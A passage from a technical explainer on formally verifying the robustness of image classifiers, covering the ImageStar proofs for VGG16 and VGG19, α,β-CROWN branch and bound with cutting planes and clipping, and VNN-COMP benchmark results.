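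A network that is easier to verify is not necessarily more robust. At an epsilon of 0.1, the network with certified training misclassified 1.89 percent of the unaltered digits, and an adversary could raise this to exactly 4.38 percent. The network with adversarial training misclassified 0.96 percent of the unaltered digits. Its error under attack is known only to lie between 4.21 and 7.21 percent, because the solver ran out of time on some images, so it may well have been the more robust of the two.

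The table gives Tjeng and colleagues' results for networks with certified training, as percentages of the test set. The attack in the third column is projected gradient descent, a standard strong method.

| Images and epsilon | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.1 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Digits, 0.2 | 95.8 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 88.6 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
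| Digits, 0.4 | 73.9 | 60.8 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.9 | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 27.1 | 23.5 | 22.4 |

The certified figures for the digits are exact, so they also show how much the attack missed. At an epsilon of 0.4, nearly a tenth of the test images had a counterexample that the attack did not find.

The CIFAR-10 rows show how much certified training lowered accuracy. The network certified at 8/255 classified 27 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, while guessing among the ten classes would get 10 percent right. These are early results, and later certified training methods have improved on them. However, these methods don't help verify the VGG16 that Simonyan and Zisserman released, because it was trained for accuracy alone and a verifier must use the bounds its existing weights give.

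## The 2020 proofs for VGG16 and VGG19

In 2020, Tran and colleagues proved robustness for the full VGG16 and VGG19 networks on an ordinary desktop computer. They computed reachable sets, the sets of all outputs that a network can produce from given sets of inputs. The proofs were feasible because the input sets were extremely small. Each was a short line segment, so it takes only one number to specify an image's position in it. If every colour value in an image could instead vary independently by up to one grey level, it would take 150,528 numbers, one for each value.

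### ImageStars

The method describes a set of images by an anchor image $c$, some generator images $v_1$ to $v_m$, and linear constraints on how much of each generator to add to the anchor. Together these make an ImageStar:

$$\Theta = \{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}.$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ can take any real values that satisfy the constraints given by the matrix $C$ and the vector $d$, whereas each coefficient in a zonotope varies freely between −1 and 1. Cutting an ImageStar in two only adds a constraint to each piece, so both pieces are again ImageStars. Exact analysis depends on this property, and cutting a zonotope usually leaves pieces that are not zonotopes.

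Tran and colleagues illustrate the method with a 4 by 4 pixel greyscale image in which the second pixel in the top row has an uncertain value of 4, give or take 2. The anchor is the image itself, the only generator is an image with a 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and the constraints are $-2 \le \alpha \le 2$.

The first operation is a convolution with the filter and bias

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = -1,$$

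which moves two pixels at a time and so produces a 2 by 2 image. A convolution is linear apart from the bias. The verifier can therefore convolve the anchor with the bias, convolve the generator without it, and leave the constraints alone. In the top-left square of the anchor, the right-hand column has 4 above 3, and the left-hand column contains a 0 and a 2. If the 0 is above the 2, the anchor gives 0 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 and the generator gives 1, so the output is $1 + \alpha$. The other three outputs do not depend on $\alpha$. The new ImageStar contains exactly the images that the convolution can produce and no others.

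Average pooling, batch normalisation and fully connected layers work the same way. VeriVITAL, the group that maintains the software, explains in its *ImageStar & VolumeStar* documentation that the generators stay in the form of images because flattening them into long vectors would turn each convolution into multiplication by a huge matrix. For the first layer of VGG16, that matrix would have 483 billion entries, nearly all of them zero, whereas the layer's filters contain only 1,728 weights.

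### Splitting or adding variables

Max pooling and ReLUs are harder because their output is not linear in $\alpha$. Max pooling the same 4 by 4 image takes the largest of $4 + \alpha$, 3, 2 and 0 in the top-left square. The largest is always either $4 + \alpha$ or 3, so the exact method splits the set where these two are equal. For $\alpha \ge -1$ the output is $4 + \alpha$, and for $\alpha \le -1$ it is 3. The split turns one ImageStar into two, each with an extra constraint.

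The approximate method keeps a single ImageStar and introduces a new coefficient $\beta$ for the uncertain output:

$$\beta \ge 4 + \alpha, \qquad \beta \ge 3, \qquad \beta \le 6.$$

These constraints allow every correct value and many wrong ones. At $\alpha = -2$, for example, the true output is 3, but $\beta$ can be as large as 6. A sloping upper limit, $\beta \le 4.5 + 0.75\alpha$, would also be valid and would remove this error, but it takes more work to find when there are several coefficients.

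For the ReLU, Tran and colleagues use a pixel with the value $-1 + \alpha$, which ranges from −3 to 1. The exact method again splits the set. The output is $-1 + \alpha$ for $\alpha \ge 1$ and 0 for $\alpha \le 1$. (Their text prints the first inequality the wrong way round.) The approximate method encloses the ReLU in the triangle from the mixed-integer encoding:

$$\beta \ge 0, \qquad \beta \ge -1 + \alpha, \qquad \beta \le 0.5 + 0.25\alpha.$$

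At $\alpha = 1$ the true output is 0 and the triangle allows anything up to 0.75.

With exact splitting, each ReLU can double the number of ImageStars, so a layer of $N$ ReLUs can turn one ImageStar into $2^N$. For the first ReLU layer of VGG16, $2^N$ has nearly a million digits. A max-pooling layer that takes the largest value in each $p_1 \times p_2$ window and has an output of size $h \times w \times n$ can turn one ImageStar into as many as $(p_1 p_2)^{hwn}$. The approximate method keeps one ImageStar per layer and adds at most one coefficient and three constraints for each ReLU, and one coefficient for each pooled value.

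The sets in the VGG experiments had a single coefficient, $\alpha$, and the exponential bounds are much too high for such sets. The input to each ReLU in a layer is a linear function of $\alpha$, so it changes sign at most once, and $N$ ReLUs can cut the set into at most $N + 1$ pieces. Tran and colleagues plotted the number of ImageStars in an exact analysis as the input set grew, and the axis for that number ends at 35.

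Both methods must first find which ReLUs are unstable and which pixels could be the largest in their square. Finding the exact range of each value requires solving a linear program. Tran and colleagues estimate that, at a hundredth of a second per program, this would take about 10 hours for a layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values, which is half the size of VGG16's first layer. They avoid most of this work by first computing rough ranges from the limits on the coefficients alone. These ranges rule out the great majority of candidates, and linear programs are used only for the rest.

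### NNV and the tests on digits

The experiments ran in NNV, a Matlab toolbox for verifying neural networks and the machines they help to control, such as a car with adaptive cruise control (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *NNV*). NNV already contained star sets, which are ImageStars with vectors in place of images. Researchers had earlier used star sets to simulate large linear systems. On one property of the 45 aircraft networks, the exact star method settled every case in 1,371 seconds, about a twentieth of Reluplex's time, and proved 42 networks safe. The approximate star method took 52 seconds but proved only 29 safe, and the zonotope method in the same toolbox proved 2 safe.

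Before turning to VGG, Tran and colleagues compared ImageStars with zonotopes and DeepPoly, both rewritten for NNV, on three small convolutional networks for handwritten digits. They took 100 correctly classified images and darkened the brightest pixels. In one setting, every pixel with a value of at least 250 dropped to between 0 and 1 percent of its original value, independently of the others. This affected 15 pixels per image on average. The table gives the results for this setting.

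| Network | Proved with DeepPoly | Proved with ImageStars | DeepPoly, seconds | ImageStars, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84% | 87% | 18 | 28 |
| Medium | 73% | 99% | 627 | 257 |
| Large | 83% | 99% | 5,221 | 232 |

DeepPoly ran out of memory on the large network in four of the nine settings. The zonotope method proved nothing on any network, and on one example it took 93 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for DeepPoly.

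There is some reason to doubt the zonotope result. Other researchers have found DeepZ, the usual zonotope verifier, several times faster than DeepPoly, and the NNV paper calls the zonotope algorithm very fast. In an appendix, Tran and colleagues also compare ImageStars with the original DeepZ software on a network for CIFAR-10 photographs. In the hardest setting, DeepZ proved 44 of 48 images robust and ImageStars proved 46, and DeepZ was faster on large input sets. The failure on digits may therefore be due more to NNV's version of the method, or to those networks, than to zonotopes themselves. The comparison with DeepPoly also used rewritten software, so its times are weak evidence of how fast the original would have been.

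### Twenty bell peppers

The VGG experiment started from 20 photographs of bell peppers. For each photograph $x_0$, Tran and colleagues used DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that makes the network choose another class. Write $x_{\text{adv}}$ for the resulting adversarial image. The set to verify was then

$$x = x_0 + (l + \delta)\,(x_{\text{adv}} - x_0), \qquad 0 \le \delta \le \delta_{\max}.$$

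The image is the original photograph at $l + \delta = 0$ and the adversarial image at $l + \delta = 1$. Values in between apply a fraction of the attack. The experiment used $l = 0.96$, 0.97 and 0.98, with $\delta_{\max}$ equal to $10^{-7}$ or $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A proof at $l = 0.96$ shows that the network still outputs the label "bell pepper" for every image between 96 percent and 96.00002 percent of the way from the original to the adversarial image.

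The approximate ImageStar method proved VGG16 robust on 17 of the 20 sets (85 percent) at all three levels and for both values of $\delta_{\max}$. It proved VGG19 robust on all 20 sets at $l = 0.96$ and 0.97, and on 19 at $l = 0.98$. DeepPoly proved the same shares. Tran and colleagues list times of 314 to 339 seconds for ImageStars. DeepPoly's times were similar except in two settings, where it took 469 and 885 seconds.

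Three of the VGG16 sets may lack a proof simply because VGG16 gives those images another label throughout the set. Loose bounds are probably not the cause. Bounds get looser as a set grows, but doubling $\delta_{\max}$ made no difference, and neither did changing the method. Tran and colleagues do not say whether VGG16 had classified all 20 original photographs correctly, although they do say that the original digits were classified correctly.

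They also suggest that deep networks may be more robust than shallow ones, since VGG19 did better than VGG16 and the larger digit networks did better than the smallest. The VGG results are weak evidence for this because the difference is at most three photographs, all of the same kind of object. A level of 96 percent is also relative to an attack, so if DeepFool produced a separate attack for each network, the same percentage could be a larger change for one network than for the other. In their own test on a single photograph, VGG16 was robust at levels where VGG19 was not.

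### One bell pepper, analysed exactly

Tran and colleagues ran the exact and approximate methods on one pepper photograph, at levels from 50 percent to just under 99 percent of the attack. Both methods proved VGG16 robust at every level, in 59 to 68 seconds. The table shows the VGG19 results for $\delta_{\max} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$.

| Share of the attack | Exact verdict | Seconds | Approximate verdict | Seconds |
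|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | robust | 1,770 | robust | 197 |
| 80% | robust | 175 | robust | 201 |
| 95% | robust | 146 | robust | 122 |
| 97% | robust | 122 | robust | 107 |
| 98% | not robust | 205 | unknown | 107 |
| 98.999% | not robust | 107 | unknown | 101 |

The slowest proof was for the easiest property, the one halfway between the photograph and the adversarial image. Running time depends on how many ReLUs and pooling squares change state within the set, and that number has little to do with how close the network is to a wrong answer.

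At 98 percent the exact method returned a set of counterexamples, images that VGG19 labels "strawberry", while the approximate method could return only "unknown". The published plots of the scores suggest that this difference is smaller than it sounds. Across the set, "strawberry" scores about 6.2813 and "bell pepper" about 6.2720, and neither score varies by more than about a millionth, so running VGG19 once on any image in the set would have changed "unknown" to "refuted". The NNV paper describes such a step, in which the tool tries sample inputs whenever an approximate proof fails.

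A similar plot for a proved set, at 95 percent of the attack, shows "bell pepper" at about 6.3295 and "strawberry" at about 6.2201. The margin of 0.109 is roughly 100,000 times the amount by which it could change within the set, so one ordinary run of the network would have left little doubt about the answer. The proof also establishes that the answer stays the same along the whole segment, which a run at a single point cannot do.

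The two plots also give a rough estimate of where VGG19's classification changes from "bell pepper" to "strawberry". If the counterexample is from the 98 percent level and the scores change steadily in between, the change occurs at about 97.8 percent of the attack, which fits the verdicts in the table. The proof at 97 percent extends to 97.00002 percent, so the estimated change is nearly 40,000 segment lengths further along the same line.

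### What each set contains

A perturbation set usually surrounds a photograph. The sets in this experiment don't contain the photograph, because they begin at least halfway to the adversarial image. Each set is a line segment in a space of 150,528 dimensions, along which all the pixel values change together in fixed proportions. If one value departs even slightly from those proportions, the image is outside the set, and the proof doesn't cover it.

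The segments are also very short. Along a segment, each pixel value changes by at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ of the amount by which the attack changes it. Even if the attack turned a pixel from black to white, a change of 255 grey levels, its value would change by only about 0.00005 of a level along the segment. Two different eight-bit images differ by at least one level in some pixel value, so no segment contains two of them. Most contain none, because an image 96 percent of the way along an attack rarely has whole numbers for all its pixel values.

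Such a proof therefore adds almost nothing for an image file. The set contains infinitely many images with fractional pixel values, but a computer can tell few of them apart. The following arithmetic is not from the paper, and it depends on how the software scales the pixels. VeriVITAL's installation notes for NNV refer users to MATLAB's pretrained VGG networks, which take values from 0 to 255. In single precision, the number format in which networks usually run, neighbouring numbers between 128 and 256 are about 0.000015 apart. If the attack changes a pixel value of 200 by 5 grey levels, that value moves by at most 0.000001 along the segment, about a fifteenth of the distance to the next single-precision number. The pixel will most likely have the same stored value at both ends.

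This is slightly less of a problem for darker pixels, because small single-precision numbers are closer together. Changing a value of 10 by 0.000001 moves it by about one step. Rescaling the pixels to run from 0 to 1 hardly changes the comparison, since the steps shrink along with the values. Subtracting an average colour first, as the VGG networks do, changes it more, because mid-grey values end up close to zero, where the steps are smaller.

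The scores give a comparison that does not depend on the pixel scale. Between 4 and 8, single-precision numbers are $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ apart. In the plot for 95 percent of the attack, the whole range of the "bell pepper" score is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ wide, which is less than one step. Double precision, the format that Tran and colleagues assume when they estimate memory use, has steps about 500 million times finer, so a verifier that uses it can distinguish the ends of the segment. (Whether rounding inside a verifier can invalidate its proofs is a separate question.)

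Covering the line from the original photograph to 97 percent of the attack would take 4.85 million such proofs, each for a segment of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. At one minute each, about the time the VGG16 proof took, they would take more than nine years and still cover only one direction from one photograph.

### The case for the result

The experiment was still an advance on the earlier work with VGG16. Huang and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues had run that network on finite sets of inputs, which left open what happens between those inputs. Tran and colleagues used an ImageStar, which is a continuous set, and propagated it through all 18 ReLU layers and all five max-pooling layers of VGG19. In exact mode they did this without any over-approximation, which showed that exact set propagation through a network of this size was possible.

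It was also practical to compute. Convolution takes little time when there is only one generator, because the verifier applies each filter to two images instead of one. For VGG19 at 50 percent of the attack, the 16 convolutional layers took 3.5 seconds and the three fully connected layers took 2.7. Max pooling took 114 seconds and the ReLUs took 76, almost all of it for linear programs. The layers that contain the weights accounted for about 3 percent of the time, although the number of weights is what makes VGG networks look hard to verify.

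ImageStars can also represent pixel boxes, not only line segments. VeriVITAL's *Image Classification*, a tutorial for NNV, uses them to let every pixel of a handwritten digit vary independently by one grey level, and does the same for a traffic-sign classifier with 30-by-29-pixel images. A 28-by-28-pixel digit needs at most 784 coefficients, one per pixel. The tutorial advises starting with a small epsilon and reducing it further if most verdicts are "unknown". The group has since extended the idea to video and three-dimensional medical scans.

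### Why the sets had to be so small

Tran and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the VGG proofs concern "a small set of input states". Their discussion names the size of the input set as the most important influence on how well verifiers perform. They complain that most of the literature concentrates on network size instead, and hypothesise that existing methods which reach large networks, including their own, do so only for small input sets. The extended version makes a stronger claim that covers all methods. The NNV paper is less careful, mentioning that the tool can analyse VGG16 and VGG19 under adversarial attacks without saying how small the sets are.

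A larger set makes more ReLUs unstable and the bounds looser. Tran and colleagues point out that it also takes up more memory. This happens even in the approximate method, which uses a single ImageStar per layer, because each unstable ReLU adds a coefficient and each coefficient needs a generator image as large as the layer's whole output. With 100 unstable ReLUs in the first layer of VGG19, the generators alone take up about 2.4 gigabytes.

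The computer used for the proofs had 62.8 gigabytes of memory. At the same rate, about 2,600 unstable ReLUs in the first layer, or 0.08 percent of the ReLUs in that layer, would have filled it. For a pixel box, both this set and a zonotope would be far too large to store in full after the first convolution, before any ReLU is applied.

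## Branch and bound and the VGG16 competition benchmark, 2021 to 2026

Linear bound propagation avoids part of the memory problem because it works backwards from one margin at a time. A backward pass carries one coefficient per value in the current layer, which takes about 13 megabytes in VGG16's widest layers. The resulting bounds are loose, and since 2021 researchers have tightened them by adjusting the lines around each ReLU and, where that is not enough, by splitting the problem into cases. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools in VNN-COMP have converged on this design. The most successful is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which combines methods from a series of papers.

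### Tuning the slopes

CROWN chooses the slope $\alpha$ of each unstable ReLU's lower line, $h \ge \alpha z$, by a fixed rule. Its successor α-CROWN, from 2021, adjusts all the slopes together, step by step, using gradient ascent to raise the lower bound on the margin. The verifier can stop after any number of steps, because any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound.

A small example shows how much this can gain. Let $z = x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let $h_1 = \max(0, z)$ as before. Add a neuron $g = \max(0, z + 2)$, which is always active and therefore equals $z + 2$. Then

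$$1.6 + h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} g \;=\; 0.6 + h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} z \;\ge\; 0.6 + \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) z \;\ge\; 0.6 - 2\left|\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| .$$

If this expression is the margin, the fixed rule sets the slope $\alpha$ to 0 and gives a lower bound of −0.4. Setting $\alpha = 1$ is no better, but $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.6, which is the true minimum.

Tuning does nothing for the two-neuron network used so far. Lower the constant in its margin by one, to $2.5 - h_1 - h_2$. The smallest margin is now 0.5, so the network is still robust. Both ReLU outputs have negative coefficients, so the verifier needs only their upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. The result is

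$$2.5 - h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 0.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; -0.5 ,$$

and the verifier has to split the problem.

### Splitting unstable ReLUs

Branch and bound first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is not positive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two branches, one where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. In each branch that ReLU is exactly linear, so it no longer causes any error. The verifier bounds both branches and splits again only where the bound is still not positive.

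| Branch | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| First ReLU inactive | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 |
| First ReLU active | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| First active, second inactive | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| Both active | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The branch with the first ReLU inactive needs no further splitting. The other branch needs one more split, and the resulting three branches cover the square and prove a margin of at least 0.5. Checking every combination would have taken four cases instead of three, but the saving grows quickly with the number of ReLUs. If a network has 30 unstable ReLUs and a branch succeeds after 10 splits, the verifier avoids checking about a million combinations of the other 20.

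The last column of the table takes the minimum over the whole square, even though $x_1 + x_2$ cannot be negative in a branch where the first ReLU is active. Ignoring this constraint made no difference here, but it would if a verifier split $h_1$ in the slope-tuning example. In the active branch, that margin is $0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2}z$. Its minimum over the square is −0.4, at $z = -2$, which is outside the branch, so the split would achieve nothing.

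β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier for each split. Since $z \ge 0$ in the active branch, subtracting $\beta z$ for any $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the expression:

$$0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2} z \;\ge\; 0.6 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \beta\right) z .$$

With $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the lower bound is 0.6. The verifier tunes the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent, which accounts for the splits without solving a linear program for each branch. If it splits every unstable ReLU, the margin is linear in each branch and the best multipliers give its exact minimum there, so the method is complete in principle. With tens of thousands of unstable ReLUs, however, it has to succeed after splitting only a tiny fraction of them.

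### Cutting planes and clipping

Cutting planes, or cuts, tighten the bounds without creating branches. A cut is a constraint that every real output of the network satisfies but some points inside the triangles do not. In the two-neuron network, $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ is such a constraint, and it gives a margin of at least $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$. α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN from 2022 and BICCOS from 2024, which derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

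Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, start from the observation that verifiers discard a bound whenever it fails to prove the property. A failed bound still limits where a counterexample could be. The first bound on the two-neuron network was $0.5 - x_1$. A counterexample needs a margin of zero or less, so it must have $x_1 \ge 0.5$, and the verifier can ignore the rest of the square. On the remaining rectangle, the input to each ReLU ranges from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The upper lines become $0.8z + 0.4$, and

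$$2.5 - h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 1.7 - 1.6\,x_1 \;\ge\; 0.1 .$$

The proof is complete after two rounds of bounding, without any splits.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It takes one short formula per input. They also describe complete clipping, which tightens the range of selected neurons. Suppose the verifier wants the minimum of $a \cdot x + c$ over a box with centre $x_0$ and radius $\epsilon$, given that $p \cdot x + q \le 0$. That minimum equals

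$$\max_{\beta \ge 0} \;\; (a + \beta p) \cdot x_0 \;-\; \epsilon \sum_j |a_j + \beta p_j| \;+\; c + \beta q .$$

For $x_1 + x_2$ and the constraint $0.5 - x_1 \le 0$, the expression is −2 at $\beta = 0$ and −0.5 at $\beta = 1$, which is the correct minimum. The verifier has to find only one number, $\beta$, however many inputs there are. Zhou and colleagues report that this method is about 880 times as fast as Gurobi, with comparable accuracy.

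On a benchmark that checks the stability of a controller with six inputs, clipping cut the number of branches by up to 96 percent. It also completed proofs for a simulated quadrotor on which the earlier version of the tool had timed out. Shrinking the box should help less with photographs, because relaxed clipping narrows the range of an input only if moving that input from end to end could raise the failed bound above zero. One input can often do this when there are only six, but is unlikely to when thousands of pixel values each contribute a little. Complete clipping does not depend on the effect of a single input.

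### Why graphics processors suit these methods

Bounding a branch takes multiplications and additions on large arrays, as running a network does. The branches are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. Linear programming solvers gain much less from such hardware because they work through long sequences of steps, each of which depends on the last. They would also have too many linear programs to solve. Zhou and colleagues estimate that refining every bound in a vision transformer with 76,000 parameters would take 152,000 linear programs for each branch. For VGG16, computing an upper and a lower bound on each ReLU's input would take 27 million linear programs.

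The aircraft networks show how much faster verification has become. In 2017, Reluplex took about four and a half days to complete 41 proofs of a single property. The competition now uses 186 instances based on ten properties of the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved all of them.

### The rules of the competition

*VNN-COMP 2023 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) defines an instance as one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. Brix, Müller and colleagues explain that each property describes a counterexample. A tool therefore proves robustness by showing that no input fits the description. Researchers who propose a benchmark choose its time limits, which can total at most six hours.

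The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) uses instances generated from a random seed. Teams must choose their settings before the organisers publish the final instances, which makes it harder to tune a tool to particular problems. The tools run on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025, teams could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory but no graphics card, or one with 32 virtual processors, 128 gigabytes of memory and a 24-gigabyte graphics card. They could also choose an older machine with a smaller card.

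The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, regardless of how many instances the benchmark has. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. VGG16 did not get enough votes in 2025 and went into the extended track, where only four tools have results for it.

### VGG16 in the competition

Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the VGG16 benchmark, which dates from the 2022 competition, to test verifiers on larger networks. It has one network and 18 instances. Each instance takes an ImageNet photograph and lets some of its input values vary within an interval. The smallest sets change a single pixel and the largest change all 150,528 values. (The benchmark's description calls these "pixels", though a 224 by 224 image has only 50,176 pixels, each with three values.)

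A random seed selects which pixels can vary, and the selection stays the same throughout the proof. The resulting input sets are much smaller than those defined by L0 distance. Ruan and colleagues asked whether changing any single value in the image could change VGG16's answer. A competition proof for one pixel covers only that pixel, so covering every position would take 50,176 proofs.

Single-pixel sets also leave most of the network's early layers unaffected. A 3 by 3 filter covers each pixel from at most nine positions, and the first layer has 64 filters, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3,211,264 ReLUs, or 0.02 percent. The effect spreads with depth and can reach most of the last convolutional layer, but nearly half of the network's ReLUs are in the first two layers. If the whole image varies, any ReLU might be unstable.

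The table gives the 2025 results.

| Tool | Main method | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| nnenum | Star sets and ImageStars | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| NNV | Star sets and ImageStars | 0 | 1 | 17 |

With a total limit of six hours, the tools had at most 20 minutes per instance on average. In 2020, Tran and colleagues needed about five minutes for an approximate proof on VGG16, and the sets they verified were tiny line segments. NNV, the toolbox that produced those proofs, did not prove any instances in this benchmark.

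ImageStars themselves are unlikely to be the reason, because nnenum also uses them and proved 14 instances without a graphics card. nnenum works at several levels of abstraction and has added zonotopes and simple linear bounds, which take less computation than exact star sets. NNV also starts with approximate methods and leaves exact analysis until last, so the order of the methods doesn't explain the difference. Differences in the two programs' speed and memory use may matter more, but the competition results don't show how much each cause contributed.

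All four tools refuted the same instance, since α,β-CROWN proved all the others and a valid counterexample to any of them would have contradicted its proof. NNV searches for counterexamples by running the network on a fixed number of samples. Adversarial examples are usually too rare to find this way, so this one was probably easy to find. The input set may have been large, or the network may already have misclassified, or nearly misclassified, the original photograph.

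### How large the proved sets were

Seventeen proofs on a network this large is a striking result, but the totals do not show how strong the proofs are, or even whether any of them covers a whole image, with all 150,528 values allowed to vary. α,β-CROWN solved every instance, and the tools refuted only one. If two or more instances let all the values vary, at least one of the proofs must therefore cover a whole image. If only one instance did, it could be the one the tools refuted.

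Epsilon matters just as much, but the competition report's description of the benchmark does not give it. Each instance's specification file sets lower and upper limits for each input value, and the strength of the proof depends on these limits. If all 150,528 values can vary by half a grey level, the only eight-bit image within the limits is the original photograph. A set in which only ten values can vary, by up to 20 grey levels either way, has far fewer dimensions but contains up to 41^10 eight-bit images, about 13 million billion.

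The pixel sets still improve on the line segments of 2020, because they surround a photograph and each chosen value varies independently.

Competition results since 2022 reflect changes in which tools competed as well as in the methods. MN-BaB and VeriNet placed second and third overall in 2022, according to VNN-COMP, and neither competed in 2025. α,β-CROWN won overall every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues, who are among its developers. The 2026 results were scheduled for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

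### Smaller networks that are harder to verify

α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 instance in 2025 but left many instances undecided on networks that are much smaller.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
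| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

(NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, but 19 of them were wrong under one of the competition's two rules for accepting counterexamples.)

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, yet the tool left 37.5 percent of their instances undecided. The synthetic lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but were easy to verify because only two inputs vary, and five of the seven tools solved all 32 instances.

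The selection of instances also affects these numbers. For the ResNets, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust, to make the benchmark harder. On CIFAR-100 they kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18 percent of the total, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. They did much the same for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For the transformers, they removed both the easy images and those that had been successfully attacked, which explains why α,β-CROWN refuted none of the remaining images.

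The share of proved instances is therefore not certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet the share is 68.5 percent, but that figure excludes all the images that had easy proofs. The table also does not show that VGG16 is easier to verify than a small transformer, because the VGG16 description mentions no filtering by difficulty and some VGG16 instances change only one pixel.

Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs on TinyImageNet took between 10 and 25 seconds, including about 6 seconds of start-up time, against a limit of 100 seconds. Finishing well within the limit is typical of proofs by branch and bound, because the search ends quickly if a few splits raise the bound above zero. Otherwise, the number of branches doubles with each further level of splitting, so a slightly longer time limit makes little difference.

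### Training and unstable ReLUs

The networks also differ in their training. Both ResNet benchmarks come from α,β-CROWN's own team, which trained the networks using CROWN's bounds. The two transformers were trained mainly with adversarial training, the first at an epsilon of 2/255 and the second at 1/255. The second also had a small amount of certified training with interval bounds, weighted at 0.01. On unaltered images from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the first is 59.8 percent accurate and the second 62.2 percent.

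The team also simplified the transformers, using two or three layers and few attention heads, the components that relate different parts of an image. The team replaced the standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. Even with these changes, an epsilon of 1/255 was too large for more than a third of the selected images. A released VGG16 has not been adapted for verification in this way.

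One benchmark separates the effect of unstable ReLUs from everything else about a network. Relusplitter, from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more unstable ReLUs. A simple identity shows that this is possible:

$$z \;=\; 1 + \max(0,\, z - 1) - \max(0,\, 1 - z) .$$

If a neuron's input $z$ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, its ReLU is stable and passes $z$ through unchanged. The right-hand side has the same value, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. A linear-bound verifier must enclose each between lines, which introduces an error that the original network did not have.

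The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, all with fewer than 650,000 parameters. Of the benchmark's 220 instances, α,β-CROWN left 49 undecided, PyRAT left 143 and nnenum left 196. The rewritten networks are exactly as robust as the originals, so an "unknown" verdict can result from how a network was written and is weak evidence of how it behaves.

### Memory and splitting the network into parts

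Input size is a further difficulty. Only one image benchmark in the competition, supplied by Collins Aerospace, has more inputs than VGG16. It has 1.2 million inputs but only 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT found counterexamples for all six instances. Verifiers can therefore find counterexamples at that input size, but the benchmark does not test whether they can prove properties, because none of its properties is true.

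Memory becomes an obstacle to proofs when the verifier bounds the neurons in the hidden layers. Each of VGG16's last three convolutional layers has 100,352 neurons. If the verifier ran a separate backward pass for each neuron, it would have up to 3.2 million coefficients per neuron by the time it reached the first layer. Storing all the coefficients for one of these layers at once would take about 1.3 terabytes, more than 50 times the memory of the competition's largest graphics card.

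The verifier can reduce this by processing the neurons in batches, skipping those that bounds needing less computation have shown to be stable, or using interval bounds in some layers. Batches take more time, and interval bounds are looser. Skipping stable neurons has neither drawback, but it helps most when the perturbation set is small.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a framework that reduces memory use by dividing the network into parts and applying an existing verifier to each part separately. The general idea is to prove that the values leaving the first part always lie in some set, and then to assume only this about the values entering the next part. If every step succeeds, the property holds for the whole network.

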